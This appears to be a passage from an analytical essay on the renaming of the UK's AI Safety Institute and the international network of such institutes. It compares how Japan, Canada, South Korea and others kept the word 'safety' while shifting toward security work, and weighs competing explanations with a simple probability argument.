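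A year later the network's members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development in its announcement of 9 December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Murakami instead dates the renaming to February 2026.

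Nobody explained what was wrong with the old name. The trade publication MLex noted the missing word in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

One possible reason is that the old name had never fitted every member. In 2024 the founders had to describe themselves as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices". Six of the ten then had an institute with "safety" in its English name, or were opening one that month. By December 2025 the number was five, because Australia now qualified and Britain and the United States no longer did, and Kenya had no institute at all.

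American discomfort is another possible reason. The United States had called the group together and chaired it in its first year, and its commerce secretary had since removed "safety" from the name of his own institute. The remaining members may have thought a neutral title was worth accepting to keep the Americans in the group. Both reasons could be true, and it is hard to choose between them without a record of who proposed the new name. Five safety institutes, a security institute and a centre for standards could also all accept the words "measurement", "evaluation" and "science".

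The British officials who announced the change did not propose the word "security" for the Network. If ministers had thought it the accurate term for testing advanced AI, and not just one that suited a single British body, they had an obvious chance to say so.

Since then, the Network has worked largely on testing methods. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed, among other things, that testers should state their objective in advance, report their uncertainty and check that results hold across languages and cultures. They finished their first joint guide in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It builds on a NIST document and covers how outside testers can choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out a model's best performance.

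This is a fairly pure case of normative isomorphism, since the people writing the guide attend the same research conferences and share tools. Murakami's institute planned to reuse open-source software, including Inspect, which the British staff had built, and to write its own code only for what was distinctively Japanese. The members could do all this without agreeing on a name.

### Security work under the old name

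Although the names stayed the same, the work of several institutes moved in the direction Kyle had described, and Japan's changed most. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in Japan's institute, including the defence ministry, the police and the National Security Secretariat, according to Japan AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). Two years after its founding, its managers revised its mission to include helping to deter national security threats from AI. In July 2026, with Mythos in mind, the cabinet promised in a revised national AI plan to strengthen the institute drastically, and said that Japan should avoid relying too much on particular countries or companies, according to Jiji Press's *サイバー攻撃対策「不断に強化」* (2026).

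In January 2026 the US State Department convened a four-day workshop on "CBRN AI Security" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) at South Korea's AI Safety Institute. According to the institute, about 30 of its people and 11 American representatives took part, and they also visited South Korea's defence research agency. American officials were evidently willing to do sensitive security work with an institute that had "Safety" in its name.

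The Canadian AI Safety Institute kept its name, although Canada's agreement with Britain changed its wording from "safety" to "security". The 2024 agreement was a "Science of AI Safety Partnership", while the version renewed in October 2026 is about "AI security", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). In December, Canada's government gave the institute $2 million for research on defending against cyber-attacks, as Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reported.

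Even the US moved back towards testing for danger in May 2026, when CAISI took on the evaluation of new models before their release. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) suggests that Mythos prompted the change, which Trump had previously opposed.

Even if Britain was complying with American wishes when it dropped "safety", the national institutes' names did not converge. They were fairly uniform in January 2025 and less so two years later. The institutes' subjects did converge a good deal, especially on cyber-attacks, but much of that came after models became able to find and exploit software flaws. All these governments faced that danger, so this convergence is poor evidence of isomorphism.

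The institutes did not all make the same changes, either. Murakami's May 2026 presentation still listed fairness among the main elements of AI safety, alongside security, privacy and transparency. Kyle could have taken national security seriously without refusing to let his scientists work on bias.

### What the comparison does to the explanations

The government's explanation, that the British name was misleading, correctly predicts that countries such as Canada would keep theirs. But the comparison also weakens that explanation, because institutes in Japan, South Korea and Canada took on more security work and their governments saw no need to rename them. If "safety" was accurate enough for those institutes, Kyle could have kept it in the British name.

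The comparison gives less support to the explanation that Britain imitated the United States. Every government could see the same executive orders and hear the same speech by Vance, and Britain was not alone in being uncertain about AI policy. Other countries did imitate Britain. The industry group Bitkom said the planned German institute was explicitly modelled on the British one, and wanted it to follow that model as closely as possible. Japan's prime minister set a target of 200 staff "on a par with Britain", though the institute's own plans were to grow from 30 people to 60. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that governments set up similar bodies in ten other countries, often with British help. Those who copied the Institute said so openly and wanted its technical staff and its access to AI models, whereas Kyle never named an example he was following.

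Dependence on the United States cannot have been enough by itself to make a government drop the word "safety", because more dependent governments kept it. American pressure could still explain the British change if something about Britain's position also mattered. Its institute was the best known, its government had made "AI safety" an international cause at Bletchley, and Starmer was about to visit Washington. Each of these factors is plausible, but anyone could add them after the fact to rescue the explanation.

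Britain and the United States were the two governments that publicly refused the Paris summit's declaration, and also the two that took "safety" out of an institute's name. Japan, Canada and India signed and kept the word. But the summit need not have caused either name change, because a government that was anxious to stay close to Washington, or more interested in national security, might have both refused the declaration and changed the name.

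The comparison weakens the growth explanation most, since almost every government in the table wanted growth from AI. Japan aims to become the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Canada's national strategy of June 2026 promised both to help companies expand and to strengthen "national AI safety capabilities", according to ISED's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). South Korea's AI safety institute opened with an assurance much like the one Kyle gave in Munich. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, said that it was not a regulator and would not get in the way of companies expanding abroad, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

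### How much five governments can show

The governments of Japan, Canada, South Korea, Singapore and Australia could all have dropped or avoided the word "safety" in their institutes' names, and none did. India is excluded because so little is known about its institute. If American influence had an even chance of persuading each government to avoid the word, the chance that all five would still use it is about 3 per cent (one half multiplied by itself five times). If the influence had only a one-in-five chance with each government, that figure rises to 33 per cent. The five names are therefore good evidence against a strong American influence on all these governments, but they do little to rule out a weak one.

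A weak influence would probably produce something close to the actual record. If it had a one-in-five chance of moving each of six governments, counting Britain, the most likely result would be exactly one name change, with a probability of 39 per cent. A purely British cause would produce the same record.

The calculation also assumes that each government decided independently. But their officials meet regularly, and each government could see that the others had kept the word "safety". If the five decisions amounted to only two independent ones, the chance of seeing no change under the stronger influence would be 25 per cent instead of 3. A file from Ottawa or Tokyo in which officials discussed dropping the word to please Washington, and decided against it, would be better evidence than several more rows in the table.
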